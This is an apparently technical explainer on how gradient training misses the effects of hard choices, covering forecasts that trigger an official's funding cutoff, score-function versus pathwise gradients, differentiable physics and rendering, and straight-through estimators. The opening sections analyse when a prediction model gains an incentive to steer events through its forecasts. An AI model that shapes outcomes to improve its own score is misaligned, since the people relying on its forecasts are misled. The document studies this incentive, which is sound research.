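# When gradient training cannot see that a model's outputs change decisions

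## What a gradient can and cannot see when an output triggers a choice

Most machine-learning models use many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. A loss function measures how bad the output is. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

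A model's outputs are often used to make choices. A hospital calls in the patients whose risk score exceeds a cutoff, or a route planner takes the road with the shortest predicted travel time. These are hard choices, which turn a continuous output into one of several distinct options. The two most common forms are the cutoff, which gives one result above a set value and another below it, and the argmax, which picks the option with the highest score.

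A small change in a model's output usually leaves a discrete choice unchanged. Because the gradient measures the effect of small changes, it may not reflect that a larger change would alter the choice and its consequences. Training can then produce a model that does not use its influence over the choice, even though the loss function would have rewarded it. This is a defect when it keeps a robot from finding a better movement, but many people would prefer it in a public forecaster that could improve its score by steering events.

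An effect can be missing from a gradient for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The objective may be flat around the current output. The objective may have a slope, but the usual way of computing the gradient may omit part of it. Or the calculation may leave out the path from output to outcome altogether.

### An official who acts above 0.6

Suppose a model reports a probability p that a building project will finish on time, and an official funds the project if p exceeds 0.6. An unfunded project finishes on time with probability 0.5, a funded one with probability 0.95. The loss is the squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the project finishes on time and 0 if it does not. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model have a single parameter, the report itself. With q for the chance of finishing on time, the expected loss is

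L(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

where q is 0.5 for reports up to the cutoff and 0.95 for reports beyond it.

A report of 0.5 is accurate, because the project then goes unfunded and finishes on time half the time. A report of 0.95 is also accurate, because the official then funds the project and it finishes on time 95% of the time. The expected loss is 0.25 for the first report and 0.0475 for the second, because near-certain events are easier to predict than coin flips. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting earns the best expected score when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. Here the forecast affects the outcome, so two honest reports can have very different expected losses.

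Now take the slope of the expected loss, with the report's effect on the official included:

dL/dp = 2(p − q) + (1 − 2p) · dq/dp

The term 2(p − q) is the change in loss with the project's chances held fixed. The other term is the change in loss that comes from the report's influence on the official. At p = 0.5 the report matches the chances, so 2(p − q) is zero. The rate dq/dp is also zero, because the official treats 0.500 and 0.501 alike. The slope is therefore zero, and training leaves the report unchanged. At p = 0.55 the slope is +0.1, so a training step moves the report down towards 0.5, away from the cutoff. With small steps, every run that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.5.

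The objective is flat at 0.5, so the calculated slope of zero is correct, and a better method of estimating it would also give zero. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in simulated physical systems, where gradient descent stalls in completely flat regions.

In a computer program, the official would be an if-else statement. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) notes that most software for computing gradients handles such statements well when the condition does not depend on the parameters in question, but here it does. One can write the loss with a mask π as π · (loss if funded) + (1 − π) · (loss if unfunded), where π is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. The derivative of π is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where it does not exist. The chain rule multiplies derivatives along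 each path from parameter to loss, so this zero removes the contribution of every path through π.

An argmax behaves the same way. If the official funds only the more promising of two projects, and the reports are 0.70 and 0.40, raising the lower one to 0.41 doesn't change which project gets the money.

### The slope that appears on average

Now suppose instead that the model draws each report from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and that training adjusts μ. (Fewer than one draw in a million falls outside the range from 0 to 1.) About 16% of the reports now exceed 0.6, and the official funds those projects. Training should minimise the average loss over the draws. That average changes smoothly with μ, even though the loss of a single report jumps at the cutoff. Its slope at μ = 0.5 is about −0.361, so raising the mean report would lower the average loss.

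This slope has two parts:

slope = (average of dL/dp over the draws) + (density of reports at 0.6) × (loss just above 0.6 − loss just below it)

The average is −0.143, which is twice the difference between the mean report, 0.5, and the mean chance of finishing on time, which has risen to 0.571 because some projects now get funding. The remaining part is −0.218, which is the density of the normal distribution at the cutoff, 2.42, times the change in expected loss there, −0.09 (from 0.26 to 0.17).

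The −0.143 is the averaged pathwise gradient. A pathwise gradient, also called a first-order gradient, comes from differentiating each sampled run through its own computation. It is negative here because the reports already above the cutoff are too low for the funded projects they describe. The −0.218 is the boundary term, which arises because a shift in μ moves additional reports across the cutoff. Each run's derivative is computed with its report on one side of the cutoff, so it omits this effect, and averaging more runs only makes the estimate of −0.143 more precise.

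A cutoff can affect the gradient of an average even though a draw lands exactly on it with probability zero. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018) explain why in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*. Differentiating an average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives only under certain conditions, and a region whose edge moves with the parameter violates them. Their theorem splits the true gradient into the ordinary pathwise part within each smooth region and a sum of integrals over the boundaries between regions.

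They also give a small example in which a hidden number z is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The model's predicted observation is near 5 if z is positive and near −2 otherwise. The actual observation is 0, which fits the second case far better. Training adjusts θ, the centre of a bell curve over the plausible values of z, to maximise an objective. The pathwise gradient is −θ, so training with it settles at θ = 0 whatever the observation. The true gradient at θ = 0 is about −4.2, which would push θ strongly towards negative values.

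Such an error can be hard to notice. Suh and colleagues consider an objective that is 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it. Every sampled derivative is zero, so the pathwise estimate is zero with no variance across samples, even though the averaged objective has a nonzero slope at every point.

How much the omission matters depends on the standard deviation of the reports. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the pathwise gradient alone still points in the right direction, and following it moves the mean report past the cutoff to about 0.95. With a standard deviation of 0.04 and a mean of 0.5, fewer than one report in a hundred exceeds 0.6, and the boundary term supplies −0.039 of the whole slope of −0.045. Training on the whole slope still raises the mean report to 0.95, but training on the pathwise part alone stops at about 0.504.

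The same arithmetic applies to a model that adds no noise. Suppose it reports on a thousand similar projects, its reports happen to be spread out in this way, and one parameter shifts them all together. The average loss over the projects then has a slope of −0.361, but ordinary gradient software returns about −0.143.

The missing term is also close to zero in some settings. It is a density times a jump, and the jump vanishes where the two options have the same expected loss. If the official had funded every project with a report above 0.5, the expected loss at that threshold would have been 0.25 on both sides.

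Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2026), in *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients*, proved a related result for systems that make both kinds of decision. In one of their test problems, a retailer decides in each period whether to place an order and how much of each product to buy. The quantities change the stock, which changes the probability of ordering later. Because the yes-or-no decision is random and its probabilities change smoothly, a "cross term" captures this influence and plays the same role as the boundary term. They showed that the cross term shrinks to zero on average as the yes-or-no policy approaches the best one available given the quantities. Dropping it typically worsened the retailer's results by at most 2%, though by 7% in one configuration. In their other problem, a control task with several operating modes, dropping the term improved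 results consistently.

The retailer makes both decisions to reduce the same cost, but the official has no interest in the forecaster's squared error. There is therefore no reason for the official's cutoff to lie where the jump is small.

### Recovering the whole slope by trying things out

A different way of computing the gradient avoids the problem, because it never differentiates the loss. Write N(p; μ) for the density of reports when the mean is μ. The average loss is

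F(μ) = ∫ L(p) N(p; μ) dp

Only the density depends on μ, so the derivative falls on the density alone:

dF/dμ = ∫ L(p) · (dN/dμ) dp

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function, which means that dN/dμ = N · (d log N/dμ). Substituting this turns the integral back into an average over reports:

dF/dμ = average of L(p) · (d log N/dμ)

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last factor is (p − μ)/σ². We can therefore estimate the gradient by drawing a report, multiplying its loss by (p − μ)/σ², and averaging over many draws. Training with this estimate makes reports with lower losses more likely and reports with higher losses less likely. This is the score-function gradient, which REINFORCE and the other policy-gradient methods use in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it tries.

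In the official's case the average is −0.361, which is the whole slope. The method works despite the discontinuity because it uses only the value of the loss at each sampled report, and some of the reports fall on the far side of the cutoff. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of these methods, lists the requirements: the density must vary smoothly with its parameters, and one must be able to sample from it and evaluate the cost. The cost function can be a black box. The survey's condition for the pathwise gradient is much stricter and rules out discontinuous costs.

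This estimator has high variance. Even if the expected loss of each report is known exactly, single-draw estimates vary around −0.361 with a standard deviation of about 2.3, six times the size of the slope. Averaging roughly 3,900 draws reduces the standard error to a tenth of the slope. A standard way to reduce the variance is to subtract a constant, known as a baseline, from the loss. This leaves the expected estimate unchanged because the factor (p − μ)/σ² averages to zero. With a baseline of 0.25, the standard deviation falls to about 0.8 and the number of draws needed falls to about 480. Single pathwise estimates have a standard deviation of only about 0.25, but they are centered on the wrong value.

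The trade-off gets worse with many parameters. Alvo and colleagues compared pairs of independent gradient estimates for the retailer, each computed from 512 simulated histories, and measured how closely their directions matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Score-function estimates scored above 0.05 only with one or three products, and nearly zero with more. Their mixed method, which differentiates through the smooth parts of the simulation and uses the score function only for the discrete choice, scored above 0.8 for every number of products tested while the ordering policy was still far from its best. It scored lower once the policy had improved.

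Variance can be a bigger problem than a missing boundary term. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that carefully controlling variance gave strong results on standard robot-control tasks, without any check for discontinuities. Omitting the boundary term is still an error, but it has little effect on some practical problems.

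Sampling also helps only if some of the samples cross the cutoff. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the cutoff lies five standard deviations above the mean, and about one report in 3.5 million crosses it. The average loss still has a slope of about −0.000007, and the score-function gradient is still correct on average, but a training run of ordinary length would not sample such a report.

Another remedy is to soften the cutoff. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* replaces the step in the mask with a smooth one, and gives the condition that it should be informative near the switch without being so steep that the gradient explodes. (A relative of this idea, the straight-through estimator, keeps the hard choice and treats it as smooth only when computing the gradient.)

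The steepness of the official's response matters. Suppose the official's probability of funding rises from 0 to 1 over a band of reports 0.001 wide around 0.6. This makes the objective continuous, and the pathwise gradient is correct on average. But the missing −0.218 comes entirely from reports inside the band, each contributing a slope of about −90, and only one report in 400 lands there. With 100 reports per batch, nearly four batches in five contain no such report and give an estimate near −0.143. Suh and colleagues use "empirical bias" for this situation, in which an estimate is right in the long run but looks precise and is wrong in any sample of realistic size. A wider band avoids the problem, but it trains the model for a more gradual official than the real one.

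### When the calculation leaves out the outcome

So far the slope has included the official's response, at least in principle. Much of machine learning leaves that response out from the start. A stop-gradient is an instruction to keep a quantity's value but treat its rate of change as zero when differentiating, even though the quantity depends on the model.

The effect is easier to isolate without the hard choice. Suppose the official instead spreads effort in proportion to the report, so that the chance of finishing on time is q = 0.4 + 0.5p and every small change in p changes q. The software differentiates the loss (p − y)², with the outcome y entered as a plain number. Because that number doesn't include any record of its dependence on p, the software treats it as a constant even without an explicit stop-gradient. The average gradient is therefore 2(p − q) = p − 0.8, and training settles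 at a report of 0.8, which is accurate and has an expected loss of 0.16. The full derivative of the expected loss, which includes the official's response, is −0.3 at every value of p, so the report with the lowest expected loss is 1. That report is inaccurate, since the true chance is then 0.9, but its expected loss is only 0.1.

In a post on oracles, AI systems that only make predictions, Treutlein and Hudson attribute the difference to the order of differentiating and averaging. Differentiating the score of each observed outcome and then averaging holds the outcome's probability fixed, while averaging first includes the prediction's effect on that probability. They note that policy gradients include this effect. In the example, a score-function gradient computed from varied reports and the outcomes that followed them would recover the −0.3.

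Research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what happens, makes the same division. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the standard gradient, which holds the data distribution fixed, separately from the indirect effect through the shift in that distribution, and uses both to update the model. These correspond to the two terms in the official's slope.

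Training on recorded data cuts the path from report to outcome more thoroughly. Suppose the official with the 0.6 cutoff never saw a forecast during the recorded years, so half the projects finished on time. Varying the reports no longer helps. Against these records, a report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for a report of 0.5. If the official read the forecasts, the same 0.7 report would have an expected loss of only 0.11. The score-function gradient computed on the records at 0.5 is zero on average, which is correct because forecasts have no consequences in the records.

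The basic training of language models has this form. According to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment from preceding text that always comes from the data rather than from the model's own output. Its prediction at one point therefore doesn't affect what it must predict next. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that an oracle trained on historical data may learn a good model of the world and still never learn to affect outcomes through its predictions, since doing so had no benefit in training.

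A hard choice is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for training to miss an effect. A score-function gradient detects the effect on the official with the sharp cutoff once the reports vary enough. Training misses the effect on the official who responds smoothly as long as the software treats outcomes as fixed.

### Where training stops, and which incentives it follows

These examples separate two things that are easy to confuse. The optimum of an objective is the output with the lowest loss once all its effects count. A resting point is an output at which the training procedure makes no further change. With the sharp cutoff, 0.5 and 0.95 are both resting points and only 0.95 is the optimum. With the smooth response and outcomes treated as fixed, training rests at 0.8 while the optimum is 1. (In the terms of performative prediction, 0.8 is performatively stable and 1 is the performative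 optimum.)

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) found that existing methods for training such models, including repeated gradient descent, generally converge to a point that is suboptimal once the model's own effect on the data is counted. In its experiments, a method that estimates a gradient including this effect did better. But even the complete gradient doesn't guarantee a good solution. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that an objective that includes the model's effects can have several local minima even when the underlying loss is well behaved, so a point with zero slope need not have a low loss, as the 0.6 cutoff shows.

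*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for how an objective relates to a learner's behaviour. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

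As long as the official reads the reports, an incentive to report above 0.6 is present, because doing so can cut the loss from 0.25 to 0.0475. The incentive is hidden from plain gradient descent that starts at 0.5, but revealed to a learner that varies its reports with a standard deviation of 0.1 and uses the score-function gradient. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it is still revealed, because a learner with unlimited experience would pursue it, but a learner with a few thousand draws will not. The incentive is absent in the old records, where forecasts had no consequences, and appears on the day the official starts to read the forecasts.

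The loss function is the same in all of these cases with a live official. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues argue that a performance measure specifies only what a system should achieve, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the system achieves it. Changing the algorithm can therefore reveal a hidden incentive, as they found when they added an outer loop, which selects among trained models by their results.

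A learner that fails to pursue an incentive may have lacked capacity, training or luck, so its failure does not prove that the incentive was hidden. Hiding an incentive also does not prevent the behaviour it rewards. If the starting report is a random number between 0 and 1, four runs in ten begin above the cutoff, and plain gradient descent moves each of them to 0.95. Those runs end with the project funded and the lower loss, although nothing in their training favoured crossing the cutoff.

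## A ball thrown at a wall in a simulator

A physics simulator advances a scene through many short time steps, computing each new set of positions and velocities from the last. A differentiable simulator also computes derivatives, such as how far a ball's landing point would move if the throw were slightly steeper. It uses the chain rule to combine the derivatives of the steps. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that working backwards from the result gives the derivatives for all parameters, and that the computation needed doesn't grow with the number of parameters. This makes such simulators attractive for training robot controllers, which can have thousands of parameters.

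In a common model of contact between rigid bodies, either the gap between two bodies or the force between them must be zero. A slightly different throw can change which contacts occur, which can abruptly change the result. According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), most methods that train robots in simulation avoid the simulator's gradients because contacts cause errors in them and because contact gradients are zero when objects do not touch.

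### Clearing the wall or hitting it

A ball is thrown from the ground at 10 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away and 2.1 metres high. If it hits the wall, it drops straight down. When thrown at an angle of 39 degrees, the ball hits the wall and lands 5 metres away. At 40 degrees, it just clears the wall and lands 10 metres away.

A throw aimed at 30 degrees hits the wall, and every throw that hits the wall travels 5 metres, so the derivative of the distance at that aim is zero. If the angle varies around the aim with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, about 4% of the throws clear the wall. Raising the aim by one degree then lengthens the average throw by about 8 centimetres. The pathwise gradient averages only 1.4 millimetres per degree because it omits the boundary term, which here is the gain from additional throws clearing the wall.

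The two gradients also lead to different final aims. Training on the pathwise gradient settles at about 41 degrees, where four throws in ten hit the wall and the average distance is 8.0 metres. It stops there because the throws that clear the wall average 45 degrees, the angle of greatest range, so their derivatives cancel, and the throws that hit the wall contribute nothing to the gradient. Training on the score-function gradient, which includes the boundary term, raises the aim to about 50 degrees, where fewer than one throw in 25 hits the wall and the average distance is 9.7 metres.

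Suh and colleagues compared the two gradients on a simulated task of this kind and several others, calling the pathwise gradient "first-order" and the score-function gradient "zeroth-order". They added normally distributed noise to the controls in every case, so neither method had the advantage of a smoother objective. When they trained the throw, the pathwise run stalled in the flat region, while the score-function run found the best aim.

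In another task, the goal is for a ball to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum to it as possible. The transfer increases as the aim shifts, until the ball misses the bar. The score-function run stopped safely short of that point because some of its noisy samples missed the bar and lowered the average. The pathwise run went past that point and never recovered.

The same thing happened in longer tasks. In a task with friction, the run using the pathwise gradient improved fastest at first, then got rapidly worse when an object slid off a box. In a tennis task, a controller with 21 parameters had to bounce balls to a target over 200 time steps. The version trained on the pathwise gradient still missed many of the balls.

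Suh and colleagues also proved when each gradient is correct on average. The score-function gradient requires only a smooth controller, normal noise, and costs and dynamics that do not grow too fast, so jumps are allowed. Their proof for the pathwise gradient requires dynamics without jumps and a smoothly varying cost. As a counterexample, they use the step from 0 to 1 described earlier. A sample lands exactly on the step with probability zero, so the sampled derivatives average to zero, but the true slope is the density of the noise, which is positive everywhere.

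### When a steep ramp replaces the jump

Perhaps nothing in nature is perfectly abrupt, and many simulators do replace jumps with steep but continuous ramps. In the standard model of friction, for example, the force reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding reverses. Simulators often let it change over a narrow range of speeds instead, and a narrower range gives more realistic motion. The pathwise gradient is then correct on average but subject to empirical bias, as with the official's narrow band.

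Suppose the objective rises from 0 to 1 over a ramp 0.01 wide, and the noise has variance 1 and is centred on the ramp. The true slope of the average objective is 0.40. The derivative is 100 on the ramp and zero everywhere else, and a draw lands on the ramp about 0.4% of the time. A batch of 100 draws misses the ramp about 67% of the time and gives an estimate of exactly 0. One hit gives an estimate of 1 and two hits give 2, so no batch gives an estimate close to 0.40. With the noise-free result as its baseline, the score-function gradient gives 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.03 from the same number of draws.

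The batches that miss the ramp are especially misleading because all 100 derivatives agree, so the sample variance is zero. Suh and colleagues define empirical bias with three numbers, β, Δ and S. An estimator has empirical bias if, with probability at least 1 − β, an estimate falls in a group whose average is wrong by at least Δ and whose members all lie within S of that average. For a single draw in the example, β is 0.004, Δ is 0.40 and S is 0. They also proved that empirical bias with a small β implies a large true variance. Their formula gives a variance of at least 39 here, and the actual value is about 40, but the sample variance is zero in two batches out of three.

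Steep contact can also cause easily visible variance. In a pushing task, one block had to move another to a goal through a spring-like contact. The pathwise gradient worked better with a soft spring, and the score-function gradient worked better with a spring 100 times stiffer. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) also describes the pathwise gradient becoming highly variable as simulated contact gets closer to real contact. Suh and colleagues showed that chaotic motion has a similar effect, using a double pendulum. The score-function gradient is less sensitive to steepness because its variance depends on the size of the costs and the numbers of time steps and controls, not on the simulator's derivatives.

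### Mixing the two gradients

Since each gradient is better in some regions, Suh and colleagues combined them in what they call the alpha-order estimator. Each training step works as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of noisy runs and average their pathwise gradients to get g₁. Simulate a separate batch and average the score-function gradients to get g₀.
2. Compute the sample variances, σ₁² and σ₀², and set α = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²). This weight minimises the estimated variance of the mixture αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀.
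3. Compute B, the distance between g₁ and g₀, and ε, a bound on the likely error of g₀.
4. Compare ε + αB with γ, the largest error the user will accept. If it is no greater than γ, keep α. Otherwise reduce α to (γ − ε)/B, or to zero if ε alone exceeds γ.

The last step limits the error because the mixture equals g₀ + α(g₁ − g₀). If g₀ is within ε of the true gradient, the mixture is within ε + αB of it.

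If no sample in a batch lands on the ramp, g₁ and its sample variance are both 0, so step 2 sets α to 1 and puts all the weight on g₁, which is wrong here. If g₀ is 0.40, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.2, step 4 reduces α to 0.25. The mixture is then 0.30, which is within the accepted error.

The estimator succeeded on the throw and momentum tasks. It was slightly faster than the score-function gradient on friction and tennis, and on the pushing task it automatically favoured whichever gradient worked better. The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, because ε depends on an estimated variance and a guess at the largest likely deviation. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this is not entirely rigorous but report that it performed well in simulation.

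### The 2026 re-examination

In April 2026, Onoda and colleagues reran these tasks with the original code and found that the alpha-order estimator depended heavily on γ, which they set to values ranging from 0.005 for the throw to 100 million for stiff pushing. Small batches also make the score-function gradient so noisy that ε exceeds γ, and the method then drops the pathwise gradient entirely, just when its low variance would help most. With 10 throws per batch, this happened across the whole range of angles.

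They replaced the check with one that doesn't use the noisy score-function gradient. If a smooth function's values vary a lot across a batch, its derivatives must be large on average or vary too. Their test therefore asks whether

variance of derivatives + allowance ≥ 2(1 − c) × (variance of values)/σ² − 2 × (mean derivative)²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, the allowance covers sampling error, and c sets how far the function may depart from a quadratic. If the test fails, the method uses only the score-function gradient. If it passes, the method weights the two gradients by their variances, as in step 2 above.

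A batch that misses the ramp has only zero derivatives, but about half of its values are 0 and half are 1, so their variance is 0.25. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the left-hand side is close to zero, so the batch correctly fails the test. A batch that hits the ramp once passes, but its derivatives have a sample variance of about 100, so they get almost no weight.

The same setting, c = 0.3, worked on all the original tasks, and on the four pushing, friction and tennis problems any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same performance. Variance weighting without a check stalled on friction and tennis, which confirms that empirical bias causes real failures. Onoda and colleagues had expected the pathwise gradient to be biased on stiff pushing too, but both checks left the weights there close to those from variance alone. They concluded that the stiffness had caused variance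 rather than bias.

They then turned to three standard robot-control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a one-legged "hopper", and moving a four-legged "ant". To make bias more likely, they set the ground contact 10 times stiffer than in earlier work for the ant and 50 times stiffer for the hopper. Their method, called IVW-H, does not check for jumps. It simulates many copies of the robot in parallel and measures how much each type of gradient varies across the copies, at each time step and for each control. It weights the two gradients accordingly and passes the combined result back through the controller. Hard contact at one step can therefore reduce the pathwise gradient's weight at that step without changing its weight at other steps.

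IVW-H performed best on the ant and the hopper. On the pole task, every method except the pure score-function gradient reached a similar score. The alpha-order estimator did no better than ordinary variance weighting on the ant or the hopper, even when Onoda and colleagues varied γ from 10 to a million. They reasoned that if bias were the main obstacle, some value of γ should have improved the results, and concluded that controlling variance often matters more in practice than detecting jumps.

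Both papers find that the pathwise gradient fails at jumps, that low sample variance does not prove a gradient is accurate, and that a mixture of pathwise and score-function gradients usually works better than either alone. They differ on how to detect a jump and on how much jumps matter in ordinary robot training. Suh and colleagues suggested that bias might explain why score-function methods had succeeded on physical tasks where pathwise methods struggled. The ant and hopper results suggest that the explanation is variance instead, but they cover only two robots, and the argument from γ is indirect.

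The tasks may account for much of the difference. The outcome of a throw depends mostly on whether the ball clears the wall. A walking robot makes many contacts, and a slight change in one footfall may barely alter the total distance. In that case the boundary term would be small, and removing it would do little harm.

### When the location of the jump is known

None of these methods requires the locations of the jumps. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes another such method, which adds a correction based on sampled results to the pathwise gradient. The corrected gradient is right on average under the method's stated assumptions. In computer graphics, the locations of the jumps are available, so a program can compute the boundary term directly.

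A differentiable renderer draws an image of a 3D scene and computes how each pixel would change if an object, light or camera moved. The colour of a pixel is an average over its area. Suppose a vertical edge divides a pixel one unit wide, with a surface of brightness 0.2 on the left and one of brightness 1.0 on the right. If the left part has width x, the average brightness is 1 − 0.8x, so its derivative with respect to x is −0.8. A renderer normally estimates the average from random points in the pixel. Each point has a brightness of 0.2 or 1.0 and a derivative of zero, so the pathwise gradient is zero instead of −0.8.

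Li, Aittala and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*, solved this by also sampling points on the edges. In scenes made of triangles, all such jumps occur at triangle edges, and the scene description lists every triangle. At each sampled edge point their method computes the colour on both sides, takes the difference and multiplies it by the speed at which the edge moves. In the example this gives (0.2 − 1.0) × 1 = −0.8, the exact answer. If another object hides the edge, the colours on both sides are the same and the point contributes nothing. The general formula, as Zeng, Cai and Zhao give it in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025), is

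rate of change = ∫ (derivative of brightness) + ∫ along edges (difference in brightness × speed of the edge)

The boundary term is the integral along the edges. For the thrown ball, the edge is a single angle, 39.9 degrees, and the boundary term is the density of throws at that angle times the 5-metre jump in distance.

Li and colleagues checked their gradients against a brute-force method that renders the scene twice, shifting a parameter slightly between renders. The results agreed to within 1%, and the brute-force method usually needed 100 to 1,000 times as many samples. Finding the edges that matter is difficult because a scene can have millions of triangles, and for shadows and reflections the relevant outlines differ at each point that light reaches. Some later methods start from an edge and trace light paths outwards in both directions. Others change the variables of the integral so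 that they don't need to sample edges. *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (2024) notes that the change-of-variables methods usually have much higher variance, and proposes sampling a thin band around each edge as a compromise.

Shu and colleagues caution that these techniques need separate analysis before anyone applies them to contact. A short calculation gives the critical angle for one ball and one wall, but for a robot that makes many contacts over hundreds of time steps, the boundary depends on the whole sequence of movements and can't be read from a scene description.

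## Binary units and expert routers inside a network

The simulator's jumps came from a ball hitting a wall, but jumps can also come from discrete choices inside a neural network. A unit may output only 0 or 1, a weight may take only a few allowed values, or a small part of the network may select which of several larger parts process an input. These choices save memory and computation, but they also block the gradient, as the official's cutoff did.

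### The straight-through rule

Consider a unit that computes a number a from its inputs and outputs h = 1 if a is above zero and h = 0 otherwise. The gradient for a is

dL/da = (dL/dh) × (dh/da)

where dh/da is zero everywhere except at the cutoff. The straight-through estimator replaces dh/da with 1. In the forward pass, where the network computes its output, the unit still outputs 0 or 1. In the backward pass, where the software computes gradients, the unit counts as a function that passes a along unchanged. Each training step then lowers a by the learning rate times dL/dh. The software can compute dL/dh because the later layers accept any number as input, even though h never takes a value between 0 and 1.

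Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the rule the "straight-through estimator" in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited it to a 2012 online lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace the idea back to the perceptron, a single-layer learning machine from the 1950s. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the name is ambiguous, because some researchers use it for a constant derivative at a fixed cutoff and others for an estimator for units that switch on at random.

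One major use is quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with very few bits. In one 2-bit scheme, a weight can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor. During training, the software keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, called the shadow weight. The forward pass uses the rounded value, the backward pass treats rounding as if its derivative were 1, and the update goes to the shadow weight. A single update is usually much smaller than the gap between allowed values, so rounding the stored weight after every step would undo it. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) explain in *Beyond Discreteness* that a shadow weight lets small steps accumulate until the weight crosses to the next level.

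### Two units that flicker

Suppose the loss is (h − 0.7)². The unit cannot output 0.7, so it does best by staying on, where the loss is 0.09, compared with 0.49 when it is off. The derivative, 2(h − 0.7), is −1.4 when the unit is off and +0.6 when it is on. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step with the unit off raises a by 0.014, and each step with it on lowers a by 0.006. The unit switches on, a drifts back down to the cutoff, the unit switches off, and the cycle repeats. Over ten steps, the unit is off for three, which raise a by a total of 0.042, and on for seven, which lower a by the same amount.

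The unit is therefore on 70% of the time, and its average loss is 0.21. A smaller learning rate shrinks the movements of *a* but doesn't change the 70%. If training stops at an arbitrary step, the unit has a 30% chance of ending up off.

Suppose the loss is −h + 2h², which is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, so the unit should stay off. But the derivative, −1 + 4h, is −1 at h = 0, so training raises a until the unit switches on. The derivative is then +3, so training lowers a three times as fast until the unit switches off again. The unit is on for a quarter of the steps, so the average loss is 0.25.

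The slope at h = 0 is accurate for small changes. If h could rise to 0.25, the loss would fall to −0.125. But the unit can only jump from 0 to 1, which raises the loss well above its starting value. The straight-through rule gives the unit a gradient where ordinary backpropagation would give none, but that gradient describes a change the unit cannot make.

### What the rule optimises

To see what the rule does optimise, let the unit switch on at random with probability p. Its average loss is pL(1) + (1 − p)L(0), so the true slope with respect to p is L(1) − L(0). This is −0.4 in the first example and +1 in the second. The straight-through rule uses the derivative at whichever output occurs, which averages to

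(1 − p)L′(0) + pL′(1)

This equals 2p − 1.4 in the first example and 4p − 1 in the second, which are the derivatives of (p − 0.7)² and −p + 2p². For one unit with a quadratic loss, the rule therefore minimises the loss of a hypothetical unit that outputs the fraction p.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimator is biased but has the right sign for a single layer of units. The examples show that this does not always hold. In the first, the sign is wrong whenever p is above 0.7. In the second, the estimate is negative on average whenever p is below 0.25, although the true slope is always positive.

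Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, proved more generally that, for random choices among any number of options, the rule equals, on average, a first-order approximation of the true gradient. This approximation replaces the difference in loss between two options with the slope at one option times the distance to the other. It works well if the loss is nearly straight between the options and badly if the loss curves a lot.

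A large network's loss is averaged over many inputs. As with the forecaster's thousand projects, this average has a slope because changing the weights changes which inputs switch a unit on. This effect, the boundary term, is the entire gradient for the weights below the binary units.

Yin and colleagues compared this true gradient with the straight-through one in a two-layer network with binary units and normally distributed inputs. They tested three substitutes for the derivative of the cutoff. The identity version always uses 1. The ReLU version uses 1 for positive a and 0 otherwise, and the clipped version also uses 0 when a is large. With the ReLU and clipped versions, the average straight-through gradient never pointed against the true one. They proved that training with either of these versions and small enough steps lowers the average loss until training reaches a minimum or a saddle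 point, where the slope is also zero.

The identity version also never pointed against the true gradient, but it did not shrink to zero at some local minima, so training could not settle there. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a 20-layer network with 4-bit unit outputs reached 91.24% accuracy with the clipped version, 86.59% with ReLU and 54.16% with the identity. When Yin and colleagues started training with the identity version from the good solutions reached with the other two, using a very small learning rate, the loss rose substantially within 20 passes through the data.

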